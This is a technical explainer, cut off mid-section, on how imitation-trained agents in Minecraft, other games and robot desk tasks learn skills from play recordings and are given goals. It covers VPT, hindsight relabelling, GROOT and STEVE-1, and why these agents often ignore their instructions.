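# From imitating human play to pursuing a chosen goal: how trained agents are given an objective

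## How an agent learns to act from recordings of people playing

An artificial agent is a program that observes an environment and acts in it, such as a program that plays a video game or moves a robot arm. Engineers can build one by recording people acting in the environment and training a neural network to imitate them. Because people do many different things, the network learns many skills. It does not learn a single objective, because the people wanted different things and the recordings seldom include a description of their goals. Developers who want the agent to pursue a particular goal need a further step, such as giving the network an extra input that describes the goal or training it further with a score.

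An observation is what the agent receives at one moment, such as a frame of video, and an action is what it does next, such as pressing a key. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action given the observations so far. A reward is a number that scores what happened, and reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward.

Imitation is appealing largely because it needs no reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that people can often easily demonstrate a behaviour even when they would struggle to write a reward that produces it. Trial and error can also fail because the agent never reaches a first success. In Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather blocks and craft tools from them, taking one log from a tree requires 60 consecutive "attack" actions. Baker, Akkaya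 and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the chance of a naive random policy doing this at (1/2)^60, or about one in a billion billion.

The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which dates back at least to Dean Pomerleau's work on self-driving vehicles in 1988. It treats acting as a prediction problem. For a recording with observations *o* and actions *a* over *T* steps, training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

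$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the person took. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often players take each action in a given situation. If players jump 30% of the time, the loss is lowest when the policy gives jumping a probability of 0.3, whether or not jumping was a good idea.

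### Play data from games and from robots

Play data are recordings of people acting freely, without task labels. They come from two main sources, each of which lacks something different.

Players publish enormous amounts of video game footage, but most of it shows the screen and not the keys pressed, so the actions are missing. When a person operates a robot remotely, the control system can log every command along with the camera images, but such recordings are harder to collect in quantity. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) says that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and often human effort to supervise the robot or reset the scene. A failed attempt may also damage something. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing collections of remotely operated robot data as costly, small and lacking in natural variety, though it promotes game video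 as the alternative. A remotely operated recording counts as play only if the operator chose what to do; if somebody assigned the task, it is a demonstration.

### How OpenAI trained a policy on web video

Video PreTraining (VPT) is OpenAI's method for training an agent on game footage that doesn't record the players' actions. Its policy plays Minecraft as a person does, from the pixels on the screen and with a mouse and keyboard, taking 20 actions a second.

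OpenAI began by paying contractors $20 an hour to play the game's survival mode while a recorder saved the video and every keypress and mouse movement. At first, their only instruction was to play as they normally would. Baker and colleagues used 1,962 hours of these recordings, including sessions in which contractors had to collect as much wood as possible.

They trained an inverse dynamics model on these contractor recordings. The model is a network that infers which action produced a change on the screen. It receives 128 consecutive frames, about six seconds of play, and outputs an action for every frame. To label a frame in the middle, it can use the frames before and after it. On contractor recordings held back from training, it identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

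Baker and colleagues then collected web footage by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", which produced about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it had a presenter's face or a channel logo over the picture, or showed another mode of the game. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images removed those parts and left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labelled the remaining video in overlapping windows. The researchers kept only the predictions for the central 64 frames of each window, because near the end of a window the model has few later frames to use.

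The last stage was ordinary behavioural cloning. A policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict the inferred actions from past frames alone, over 30 passes through the data. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The result is the base agent, which has been trained by cloning on broad play but not yet directed at a goal. Its distribution over actions is called a behavioural prior, because it reflects what players usually do.

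### Why a past action is easier to infer than the next one

The scheme is useful only if the labelling network needs far less data than the policy does, and in Baker and colleagues' comparison it needed about a hundred times less. They also found that training the labelling network on more than about 100 hours of contractor play did little to further improve the policies cloned from its labels, which suggests that about $2,000 of paid play would have been enough.

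If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, and the labeller can infer this from the game's mechanics alone. But to predict whether a player is about to turn left, a network needs some information about what the player is trying to do.

Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an inverse dynamics model needs less data than a policy. The first is that it has a simpler rule to learn. In a maze, the difference between two successive positions gives the action. If the agent moved one square to the right, the action was "right". A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model, can represent that rule exactly, but it cannot represent the route through the maze, which a policy more or less has to memorise.

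The second cause is randomness. Morin and colleagues built an open grid in which the agent must travel from the top left corner to the bottom right, so every mixture of moves right and down is equally good. When the expert chose between the two more randomly, policies cloned from few examples earned less reward. Policies trained on inferred labels lost much less reward, because the positions before and after a move identify it with certainty. In general, knowing the next state can reduce uncertainty about the action but cannot increase it.

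The size of the advantage depends on the game. Across 16 simple arcade-style games, Morin and colleagues found a very large gain in data efficiency in nine and little or none in the other seven. The gain tended to be larger in games where the character moves only when the player presses a button, and smaller where momentum, gravity or moving platforms also move it.

### What the base agent does when left alone

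Baker and colleagues let the VPT policy play 2,500 episodes of 60 minutes each, with no goal and no further training. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes turned the planks into a crafting table, which is needed to make most later tools. A proficient player needs about 970 consecutive actions to make a crafting table. The agent also swam, hunted animals, killed zombies at night, took items from chests in villages, and climbed by jumping and placing a block beneath itself.

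The agent made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Part of the gap is surely due to lack of skill, but the agent's rate also reflects how often the recorded players made crafting tables, which people tend to do in the first minutes of a new game. Using titles and descriptions, Baker and colleagues could identify only about 3,000 of their 70,000 hours of recordings as early play. Even an agent that copied the whole collection perfectly would spend most of its time on other things.

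A comparison of three model sizes also suggests, though less clearly, that a lower cloning loss does not mean the agent gets more done. The smallest model, with 71 million parameters, was the worst at predicting the web players' actions but the best at collecting and crafting when it played on its own. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger models had learned to rely on visual quirks of web video that are absent from the test environment.

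A cloned policy's mistakes can compound over long episodes. The policy learns from situations that people reached, so once it makes a mistake that people seldom make, it faces an observation unlike those in its training data, where its predictions are worse and another mistake is more likely. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the loss in the extreme case, where the policy errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. In an episode of *H* steps, the first error falls at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the policy loses that step and all later ones, *H* − *t* + 1 in total. Adding these up for small ε gives an expected loss of about ε*H*²/2. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be ε*H*. Doubling the length of the episode therefore quadruples the expected loss instead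 of doubling it.

As a hypothetical example, if a Minecraft agent made one fatal error in every 10,000 actions, it would get through the 970 actions needed to make a crafting table 91% of the time. It would get through a full hour of play, which is 72,000 actions, less than once in a thousand attempts.

Foster and colleagues show that a cloned agent's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the episode, rather than quadratically, when three conditions hold: one policy with shared parameters serves every step, training uses the logarithmic loss given above, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. VPT meets the first two conditions but not the third, since human players are not consistent. For inconsistent experts, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, but that cloning can escape it when the agent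 can recover from a bad action. Minecraft probably falls between these cases, since an agent that wanders away from a tree can walk back to it, but one that dies loses everything it was carrying.

### The base agent as a mixture of players' goals

Even a perfect clone, free of such errors, would have no objective of its own. The reason can be put in one formula. Write *h* for the history, everything the agent has seen so far in an episode, and *g* for a goal that a player might have. If the policy has matched the recorded players exactly, then

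$$\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid h)\,\pi_g(a \mid h)$$

The term π_g(a | h) is the probability that a player pursuing goal *g* takes action *a* after history *h*. The weight P(g | h) is the probability that a player has that goal, given the history. The base agent's probability of taking action *a* is therefore an average of π_g(a | h) over the goals players might have had, weighted by how likely each goal is given the history.

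This is the law of total probability applied to a population of players. It describes only the network's output, so the network may or may not represent goals internally. It is also an idealisation, since a real network matches its data only approximately. By Bayes' rule, each weight P(g | h) is proportional to how common the goal g is among players, multiplied by how probable the history h would be for a player with that goal.

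Take an agent that stands beside a tree, and suppose that players in this spot have one of two goals. Thirty per cent want wood, and they hit the tree with probability 0.9 at each step and walk on with probability 0.1. The other 70% are exploring, and for them the two probabilities are the other way round. Before anything has happened, the base agent hits the tree with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, which is how neither kind of player behaves. What it does next depends on what it happened to do first:

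| History so far | Weight on "wants wood" | Probability that the next action hits the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| One hit | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Two hits | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| One step away | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The agent's own actions become part of its history. A first hit, drawn at random, is evidence that the player wants wood, so it makes further hits more likely. After a few steps, the agent looks fully committed to a goal. But over a thousand episodes, it would settle into cutting wood in about 300 and exploring in about 700, in proportion to the players it copied.

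Feedback of this kind may explain an early problem in Baker and colleagues' work. Players press nothing in 35% of frames, but the first cloned policies often did nothing in more than 95%. A player who has been idle for a second will probably stay idle, so a policy that copies players is likely to stay idle once it stops acting. Baker and colleagues responded by deleting idle frames from the training data, so the base agent copies an edited version of human play.

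The network's output must also be able to represent a mixture of different key combinations. Baker and colleagues describe a situation where half of the players move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item. A network that decides on each key separately can at best press each of the four with probability one half, so it produces one of the two real combinations only one time in eight. To avoid this, VPT's policy chooses among 8,461 joint combinations of keys, with a separate output for mouse movement.

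The formula separates competence, the π_g term that determines how well the agent cuts wood, from objective, the P(g | h) term that determines how likely it is to try. The agent in the example cuts wood as well as the players who wanted wood, but anyone who judged it by how much wood it collects would think it poor. A user who wants wood cannot directly raise the weight P(g | h), because the network's only input is the history. The user can only arrange the starting situation. Baker and colleagues write of VPT that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks", though they made a preliminary attempt to add an input for specifying tasks, using the videos' captions.

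Morin and colleagues trained a cloned policy on mazes in which the goal moved from one run to the next. When the policy was not given the goal's location, it could not reach full accuracy even after training on every possible move, because the right action in a given square varied between runs. Once the network received the location as an input, it reached full accuracy given enough examples. The inverse dynamics model reached full accuracy without the location, because identifying a step to the right does not depend on why it was taken. This is why VPT could label 70,000 hours of play without information about what the players were trying to do.

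### More games, and still no instructions

The largest recent effort of this kind, NitroGen, applied the same approach to a wider range of games. Researchers at NVIDIA and several universities released it in December 2025, after training it on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. VPT used more hours of video, but all of it was of Minecraft. Magne and colleagues recovered the missing actions from a different source, videos in which players display a small picture of a gamepad whose buttons light up when pressed. A network trained to read these pictures identified button states with 96% accuracy and was somewhat less reliable on joystick positions. The policy trained on the raw data again predicted too much inaction, so the team discarded stretches in which the player was idle more than half the time.

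The skills partly carry over to new games. Magne and colleagues held one game out of the training data, then briefly trained the model on it and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch. With 30 hours of data from a 3D action game, the pretrained model's success rate was 52% higher in relative terms on combat and 25% higher on navigation, but only 5% higher on tasks specific to that game. The skills that transfer seem to be moving and fighting, which many games share.

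NitroGen does not take instructions. Its designers adapted the network from a robot model and removed the part that processes language. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast it with Google DeepMind's SIMA agents, which also play many games but follow instructions. NitroGen produces its next 16 actions from a single frame, so its history is one picture. Magne and colleagues therefore chose test tasks in which the opening picture is enough to prompt the right behaviour. If the frame shows a boss monster, nearly every recorded player in that situation was fighting it, so P(g | h) puts almost all its weight on one goal. If it shows an open field with a tree, a river and a village, many goals are possible, and a user has no way to tell the model which one to pursue.

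## Teaching an agent to reach goals by relabelling what players did

A goal-conditioned policy takes both its history and a description of the goal as input. To train such a policy by imitation, developers need recordings in which each stretch of play is labelled with its goal, but play data have no such labels.

Hindsight relabelling produces the labels automatically. It cuts a short window out of a recording, treats the last state in the window as the goal, and trains the policy to predict the window's actions given that goal. Whatever the player had in mind, those actions did lead from the first state to the last. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, applied the idea to a simulated robot. For a window that starts at step *k* and lasts κ steps, the loss is

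$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{t=k}^{k+\kappa-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, s_{k+\kappa})$$

Here *s*_t is the state at step *t*, the network's encoding of the robot's sensor readings. The goal is *s*_(k+κ), the state at the end of the window. This is the behavioural cloning loss with the goal added as an input.

The robot is an arm with a gripper, in front of a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons that control lights. A person steers the arm through virtual reality controllers while the system records 30 observations and actions a second. In one recording, the operator picks up the block, pushes it around, uses it to push the door to the left, drops it inside the cabinet and finally drops it off the table. Windows of a second or two from this recording might yield the following training examples:

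| First state | Last state, used as the goal | Actions to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the desk, gripper above it | Block in the gripper, off the desk | Lower the arm, close the gripper, lift |
| Block in the gripper, touching the closed door | Door partly open | Push to the left |
| Block in the gripper, in front of the cabinet | Block inside the cabinet | Reach in, open the gripper |
| Block in the gripper, past the table's edge | Block on the floor | Open the gripper |

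Windows can overlap and start at almost any frame, so the largest collection in the experiments, seven hours of play, contains about 750,000 windows of any given length. Once the policy has trained on these windows, a user can prompt it with a picture of the desired result, such as the same desk with the drawer open.

### Play as a series of self-chosen goals

Lynch and colleagues define play in a way that makes this relabelling look natural. A person at play acts deliberately, even though nobody assigned the goal. They look at the current state, imagine a state they would like to reach next, consider the ways of getting there, pick one and carry it out. For example, someone who sees a ball beside a cup and wants the ball in the cup could place it there, toss it in or bounce it in.

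Deliberate play also reaches more of the states a user might ask for. To measure this, Lynch and colleagues divided the possible positions of the block, door, drawer and buttons into bins and counted the combinations that appeared in each kind of recording. Ninety minutes of play covered 4.2 times as many combinations as 90 minutes of task demonstrations, and 14.4 times as many as random movements of the arm. A person who sees a drawer tends to try opening it, which random movements seldom do.

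### Several routes to one goal

The first and last states of a window do not determine the actions between them, so the recordings contain conflicting actions for the same pair of states. For example, one operator grasps the drawer handle from above and another from below. A policy that blends the two grasps may send the gripper straight into the handle.

Lynch and colleagues' solution, Play-LMP (for "latent motor plans"), gives the policy one more input, a list of numbers *z* that represents the route. Nobody labels the routes. A plan recognition network receives the whole window and outputs a probability distribution over *z*. During training, the policy receives a *z* sampled from this distribution, along with the current state and the goal. The policy therefore has information about which route the operator took, and only has to learn how to follow it.

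When the agent is running, there is no finished window to read a route from. A plan proposal network therefore learns to suggest routes from the first and last states alone. All three networks train together on the loss

$$L = L_\pi + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{window}) \,\|\, p(z \mid s_{\text{first}}, s_{\text{goal}})\big)$$

The first term is the policy's loss in predicting the actions. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the recognition distribution (*q*) and the proposal distribution (*p*) are the same, and large when the proposal network gave a low probability to the route the operator took. At run time, the agent draws one *z* from the proposal, follows it for 32 steps, or about a second, and then draws again.

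If the weight β is too large, the penalty for disagreement between the two networks can lead the recognition network to make *z* uninformative, and the policy then learns to ignore it. Lynch and colleagues found that a β below 1 was enough to prevent this.

They also note that both networks output simple bell-shaped distributions, which may limit the plans they can represent. Suppose the recognition network encodes a grasp from above as +1 and a grasp from below as −1. A single bell curve that covers both has its peak at 0, which matches neither grasp. Training can arrange the codes to reduce this problem, but it isn't guaranteed to.

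### Play compared with demonstrations of each task

To find out whether unlabelled play can replace purpose-made data, Lynch and colleagues defined 18 tasks at the desk, such as opening the drawer, pressing the red button and putting the block on a shelf. They recorded 100 expert demonstrations of each task, about 90 minutes in total, and trained a separate cloned policy on each task's demonstrations. Play-LMP was a single policy trained only on play. In each test, it received the last state of a demonstration as its goal.

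Play-LMP succeeded in 85.5% of attempts, against an average of 70.3% for the 18 specialised policies. It learned from up to three hours of play, twice the length of the demonstrations. With only 30 minutes of play, a third of the specialists' recording time, it succeeded in 71.8% of attempts, about the same as the specialists. In these runs, the networks received the exact positions of all the objects. Play-LMP also did better than the specialists when the policies worked from camera images.

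The policies trained on play were also less fragile. When the researchers moved the arm's starting position by up to 40 centimetres, the specialists' success rates fell quickly, while the play-trained policies held up better. Play-LMP sometimes retried after a failure, and in one run it closed the sliding door on its third attempt. Lynch and colleagues attribute this to the clumsiness of play, in which an operator who drops a block often picks it straight back up. An expert demonstration set would exclude both the fumble and the recovery. Play data may therefore make errors less likely to compound, because they include many of the situations that follow a mistake.

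All of this took place at one desk with one set of objects. Lynch and colleagues did not test whether the policy would work in another room. Their method also assumes that the operator does not spend the whole session on one object.

### Adding instructions in words

A goal image is an awkward way to instruct a robot. In a simulator, the user can set up the finished scene and photograph it, but in a real kitchen the user would have to do the task first. Two of the same researchers later extended the method to accept text.

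Annotators also wrote the text in hindsight. They watched short clips of play and wrote the instruction that would have taken the robot from the first frame to the last. Their answers included "open the drawer" and "press the green button", but also "do nothing", since the operator was not following a fixed list of tasks.

Fewer than 1% of the recordings needed such a description. One encoder turned goal images into a list of numbers, a second turned sentences into a list of the same kind, and a single policy learned to act on either. At each training step, the researchers computed the cloning loss on a batch of image goals and a batch of text goals and averaged the two. The policy learned most of its motor skill from the plentiful image goals and learned to connect words to those skills from the small labelled share. At run time, the agent followed several typed instructions in a row without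 a goal image. When the researchers added a language model already trained on large amounts of text, the agent could also follow instructions in 16 languages.

### GROOT and the reference video as a goal

*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a Minecraft agent, also called GROOT, that takes a whole video clip as its goal. A user shows the agent a few seconds of somebody doing something, and it tries to do the same in its own surroundings. It trained on OpenAI's contractor recordings, without text or task labels.

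Training cuts the recordings into clips of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. A video encoder receives a whole clip and compresses it into a goal embedding, a list of numbers *g*. The policy then has to predict the player's actions in the same clip, from the frames so far and the embedding. The loss for one clip is

$$L = \sum_{t} \Big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, g) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(g \mid s_{1:T}) \,\|\, p(g \mid s_{1:t})\big)\Big]$$

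where *s*_(1:t) stands for the frames up to step *t* and *s*_(1:T) for the whole clip. The distribution *q* comes from the encoder that receives the whole clip. The distribution *p* comes from a second encoder, which receives only the frames so far and so has to guess what the player is about to do. That guess plays the same role as the weight P(g | h) in the formula for the base agent, although the goals here are points in a learned space and need not match any goal a person would name.

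Cai and colleagues derive this loss from the problem of predicting the rest of a video. The next frames depend on what the player is trying to do and how the game responds to each action. The game responds to a given action in the same way whatever the player's goal, so its response drops out of the training problem. This leaves a policy that depends on the goal and an encoder that infers the goal.

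The KL term limits how much information *g* can contain. Without it, the encoder could pass on incidental details of the clip, such as the shape of the hillside, because they would also help predict that player's actions. Such details are useless in a different place. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the KL term doubled the seagrass the agent collected and increased the wood by half. Both tasks require the agent to adapt to new terrain. The term made little difference to shooting with a bow, which is much the same anywhere.

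To see what the encoder had learned, the researchers fed it clips of seven activities, including chopping trees, hunting and trading with villagers. The embeddings grouped by activity, though those for chopping trees and harvesting crops partly overlapped, probably because the player holds down the attack button in both.

The main evaluation was a tournament on 30 tasks. Human judges watched pairs of 30-second recordings of different agents, or of experienced players, and chose the one that did the task better. Cai and colleagues turned 1,500 such judgements into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which the probability that A beats B is

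$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

GROOT's rating was 150 points higher than the best competing agent's, a version of STEVE-1 that takes a 16-frame clip of the desired outcome. Under the rating formula, that gap corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons. Human players were still rated far higher. GROOT had a large advantage in building and tool use, where the order of steps matters, while STEVE-1 was better at crafting. GROOT built a snow golem in only 60% of attempts, and it often failed because it could not tell the items in its inventory apart.

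### What images, clips and text can express

Each format leaves out something that a user may care about.

| Goal format | What it expresses well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The exact arrangement of objects at the end | The method, the speed, and which parts of the picture matter |
| Video clip | A procedure, a manner of moving, an activity without an end | Which features of the clip to copy |
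| Text | A few chosen features, an order of steps, a prohibition | Exact shapes and positions |

Lynch and colleagues give "open the drawer slowly" as an example of an instruction that a goal image cannot convey, since the open drawer looks the same however fast it was opened. Cai and colleagues make a similar point about a picture of a finished house, which does not show how to build it.

An instruction to keep doing something is even harder to convey with an image. A player tunnelling horizontally faces much the same stone wall at the end of a clip as at the start, so the agent seems to have reached the goal already. Cai and colleagues tested such a case in a search for diamonds, which lie in a narrow band of depths far underground. They gave each agent a clip of digging straight down, then switched to a clip of horizontal mining once it reached the right depth. GROOT stayed at that depth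 for a long time and found diamonds in 4 of its 25 runs (16%). STEVE-1 soon drifted downwards, got stuck in the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world and found none. Four successes against none is weak evidence on its own, but the agents' depth records show the same difference.

A clip can also combine goals. When Cai and colleagues joined a clip of tree chopping to one of hunting, GROOT chopped trees in the forest and hunted on the plains, but at about 60% of the rate it reached with a clip of one activity.

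A prohibition such as "do not break the window" is hard to express in any of the formats. Suppose a user wants the agent to fetch an item from a house without breaking the window. A goal image can show the item in the agent's hand and the window intact, but it also shows the weather and the position of every cow, with no indication that the window matters more. An agent that broke the window and replaced it would also match the image. A clip of a player fetching the item through the door does not show whether the player was avoiding the window or just found the door closer.

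A text goal can include a prohibition, such as not breaking a window, but relabelled data are unlikely to teach it because hindsight relabelling turns events that happened into goals. An annotator describing a clip has little reason to mention a window that stayed whole. Even if annotators always mentioned it, the phrase would accompany nearly every kind of behaviour. To learn what difference the phrase makes, the policy would need comparable clips in which a window broke and which annotators described differently.

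Cai and colleagues rejected text for GROOT because they thought detailed descriptions of enough gameplay would be prohibitively expensive. The robot work needed descriptions for under 1% of its data, but its clips showed short movements at one desk, which a single sentence can describe. A clip of someone building a house would need a much longer description.

### When the outcome was not what the player wanted

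Hindsight relabelling assumes that whatever happened was what the player was trying to achieve, which is often false. If an operator reaches for an upright block, misjudges the distance and knocks it over, relabelling turns the mistake into an example of how to reach the goal "block lying on its side". Side effects cause a similar problem. When the operator in the recording above pushes the door with the block, both the door and the block have moved in the last state, and nothing marks moving the door as the goal.

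For some purposes this does no harm. The fumble did lead to a fallen block, so it is a correct example of how to reach that state. Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch (2020), in *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans*, provide evidence that a window can be useful even when the behaviour in it had no goal. They cloned a policy without a goal input from 32 minutes of human play, let it run at the same desk for ten hours, and relabelled the results. A goal-conditioned policy trained only on the human play succeeded in 65.6% of attempts at the 18 tasks. Adding the ten hours of machine play raised this to 74.6%.

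The quality of the movements still mattered. Adding recordings of random actions made the policy worse, and adding play from a smaller, less accurate clone reduced success to 54.2%. The clone that helped had copied people who had goals, so its movements kept much of the structure of purposeful play. The experiment shows that an individual window does not need an intention behind it, but purposeless movement may not work as well.

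Mistaken labels matter more when they affect how the agent reaches a state. Suppose that in 60 of every 100 windows that end with a fallen block, the operator pushed it over on purpose, and in the other 40 a grasp went wrong. A policy that fits the data perfectly will topple the block with a botched grasp 40% of the time. The user gets the requested outcome, but a robot that closes its gripper clumsily could damage something more delicate than a block. Outcomes that depend on luck are also a problem, because a lucky success gets the same label as a skilful one.

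*PLATO* (Belkhale and Sadigh, 2022) addresses a problem more common than accidents. Fixed windows of a second or two often end in the middle of an action. If an operator wants to grasp a block and move it, and the window ends just before the grasp, the goal shows the block exactly where it started. Because this goal doesn't indicate why the operator moved, the policy learns to associate "leave everything as it is" with a reach towards the block in one window, and towards the drawer or the buttons in others.

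PLATO addresses this by cutting the recording where contact with an object begins and ends, which gives an approach, an interaction and a period afterwards. The training goal comes from the end of the interaction or the period after it, so it includes effects such as a block that keeps sliding after the gripper lets go. Given this goal, the policy has to predict the actions of both the approach and the interaction. A reach towards a block can therefore be labelled "block moved to the right", even though the gripper has not yet touched it.

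Belkhale and Sadigh also change what the latent variable *z* represents. In Play-LMP, it represents whatever the arm did during a window, including movements that had no effect, whereas in PLATO it represents what happened to the object, such as a push from the left or a lift. At run time, the network that proposes *z* receives only the object's current and desired states, so the arm's starting position cannot distort the proposal. Belkhale and Sadigh report that PLATO substantially outperformed Play-LMP on complex tasks with blocks, mugs, drawers and cabinets, both in simulation and on a real robot.

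This corrects the labels of windows that end too early, but it does not distinguish accidents from intended outcomes. If a block slips out of the gripper and falls, the contact also ends, and the method labels the block on the floor as the goal. The method also assumes that people's goals are changes to objects, which is reasonable at a desk but less so in Minecraft, where players also explore, flee from monsters and look at the view.

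GROOT avoids choosing a final state, but the goal of a clip can still be ambiguous. A clip of someone who walks up to a tree and chops it could mean "get wood", "walk forward" or "stay in the forest", and the training loss rewards any embedding that helps predict the player's actions. For the tournament, players recorded six candidate clips per task, and Cai and colleagues chose the most relevant one. They found GROOT quite sensitive to the choice of clip. They attribute this to the goal space having formed without human guidance, so that it may not match how people interpret a clip. They suggest further training on human preferences to improve the match.

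## Why an agent ignores its instruction and what makes it obey

A trained agent may ignore its prompt, the goal input a user gives it at run time without changing its weights. Steerability is how much an agent's behaviour changes in the intended direction when its prompt changes. It is separate from competence, which is the agent's skill at an activity once it is doing it.

An agent that chops down trees quickly whatever the user types is competent but not steerable. One that runs to the nearest tree when asked for wood and to the nearest lake when asked to swim is steerable, even if it never chops down a tree. A single success rate doesn't separate competence from steerability, so a test of steerability has to compare the same agent under different prompts. If the agent collects 20 logs whether the prompt asks for wood or seeds, the prompt has had no effect.

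### Steering with the players' own commentary

Players often talk while recording their games and sometimes announce what they are about to do, such as chopping trees to make an axe. Baker and colleagues used this commentary to give VPT a text input. About 17,000 hours of their web video came with captions. They cut this video into 30-second chunks and gave every frame in a chunk the same text, which consisted of all the captions that appeared during the chunk plus one line before and one after. A text-embedding model turned the text into 4,096 numbers. A small new network processed these numbers, and the policy added the result to its encoding of each frame. The researchers then continued behavioural cloning for four passes through the captioned video.

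The agent played 1,000 five-minute episodes with each of seven sentences, such as "I'm going to collect seeds". It travelled significantly farther when the sentence was about exploring or finding water. It collected more seeds, oak logs or dirt when the sentence was about collecting them, and also collected more dirt when prompted to dig as far as possible.

Other prompts failed to make the agent gather flowers or hunt animals, and after watching recordings, Baker and colleagues were not convinced that a prompt to make a house brought it any closer to building one. When they gave the agent various materials and an open crafting window, prompting it to make a particular item had no significant effect on what it made. If it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was prompted to make a wooden one, a weaker tool, it often made the stone one because players usually make that next.

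Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the pickaxe. The two recipes have the same layout and differ in one material, so an agent that can make the stone tool has nearly all the skill it needs to make the wooden one. But hunting is hard as well as rare, so lack of skill could explain the failure there. Baker and colleagues concluded that the agent's steerability was "still too weak to be practically useful".

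### How habit outweighs an instruction

The formula for the base agent, which averages over the goals that players might have, suggests why the caption had so little influence. Write *c* for the caption. If the caption tells us about a player's next action only by telling us about the player's goal, then a policy that has matched its data perfectly follows

$$\pi(a \mid h, c) = \sum_g P(g \mid h, c)\,\pi_g(a \mid h), \qquad P(g \mid h, c) \propto P(g \mid h)\,P(c \mid g, h)$$

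The caption changes only the weights on the goals. Each goal's new weight is its weight from the history multiplied by how likely a player with that goal is to say those words.

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of players with these materials make the wooden pickaxe and 90% make the stone one, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that players who make the wooden one are 2.25 times as likely to have mentioned a wooden pickaxe in the surrounding half-minute. When the caption mentions a wooden pickaxe, the odds become 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4. A policy that has learned the data correctly will therefore make the stone pickaxe 80% of the time when a user asks for a wooden one.

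A factor this low is plausible for spoken commentary. Thirty seconds of play contain 600 actions, and the speaker may be describing the previous job, planning the next one or greeting viewers. A typed command is a much more reliable sign of what the user wants, but the policy gives it only as much weight as commentary had in predicting what the recorded players did. The screen alone often predicts the next action well, so the policy gains little in training from using the caption.

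### How STEVE-1 turns a sentence into a goal

A better goal label would correspond closely to the actions it accompanies. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built such labels from the video itself and used them to make VPT follow instructions, with $60 of extra training.

The method depends on MineCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP converts 16 frames of video, less than a second of play, into an embedding, and a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training moved the embeddings of a clip and its transcript closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so the embedding of a clip of someone chopping a tree should be close to that of the words "chop a tree".

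Lifshitz and colleagues first taught the policy to act on video embeddings, using hindsight relabelling with several goals in each recording. In a stretch of 640 steps, for example, the first few goal changes might come at steps 120, 180 and 350. The goal for steps 1 to 120 is then the embedding of the 16 frames ending at step 120, and the goal for steps 121 to 180 is the embedding of the 16 frames ending at step 180. The gaps between changes vary at random from 15 to 200 steps, so each lasts at most ten seconds. Training minimises the usual goal-conditioned cloning loss, with the current embedding *z* as the goal.

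Because the goal changes partway through a recording, the policy also gets practice at switching goals, as it must when a user types a new instruction. To add more practice, Lifshitz and colleagues recorded several versions of VPT playing, switched between them at random moments and sometimes turned the agent to face a new direction. These recordings supplied 15 million of the 54 million training frames, and OpenAI's contractors supplied the rest.

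The resulting policy accepts a clip as its goal, but not a sentence. MineCLIP embeds a sentence near the matching clips, but not exactly where a clip would be, and the policy has trained only on clips. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller network to turn a sentence's embedding into that of a clip that would fit it. The output is partly random because many clips fit "chop a tree". At run time, MineCLIP embeds the sentence, the small network converts the result into a clip embedding, and the policy uses that as its goal.

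The small network needed few human labels. The researchers described 2,000 clips by hand, totaling less than half an hour of video. They had a language model write 8,000 more instructions and used MineCLIP to find the five closest clips for each of the 10,000 sentences. To test the system on instructions outside this set, they removed every sentence containing "dirt" or "dig" and retrained the small network. The agent still dug holes and collected dirt when asked, probably because MineCLIP had already learned those words from the web.

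An agent can follow goals of this kind too literally. Many of the clips MineCLIP found showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, and an agent given one of these clips as its goal avoided breaking blocks. Lifshitz and colleagues fixed this by taking each goal from a moment eight frames later, when the block was more likely to have broken.

### Guidance

Even with these closer labels, the prompted policy often fell back on what players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected for this with guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the difference between the prompted and the unprompted action probabilities. During training, they removed the goal at random 10% of the time, so the same network learned to predict actions both with a goal and without one. At run time, they compute both predictions for every action and combine them:

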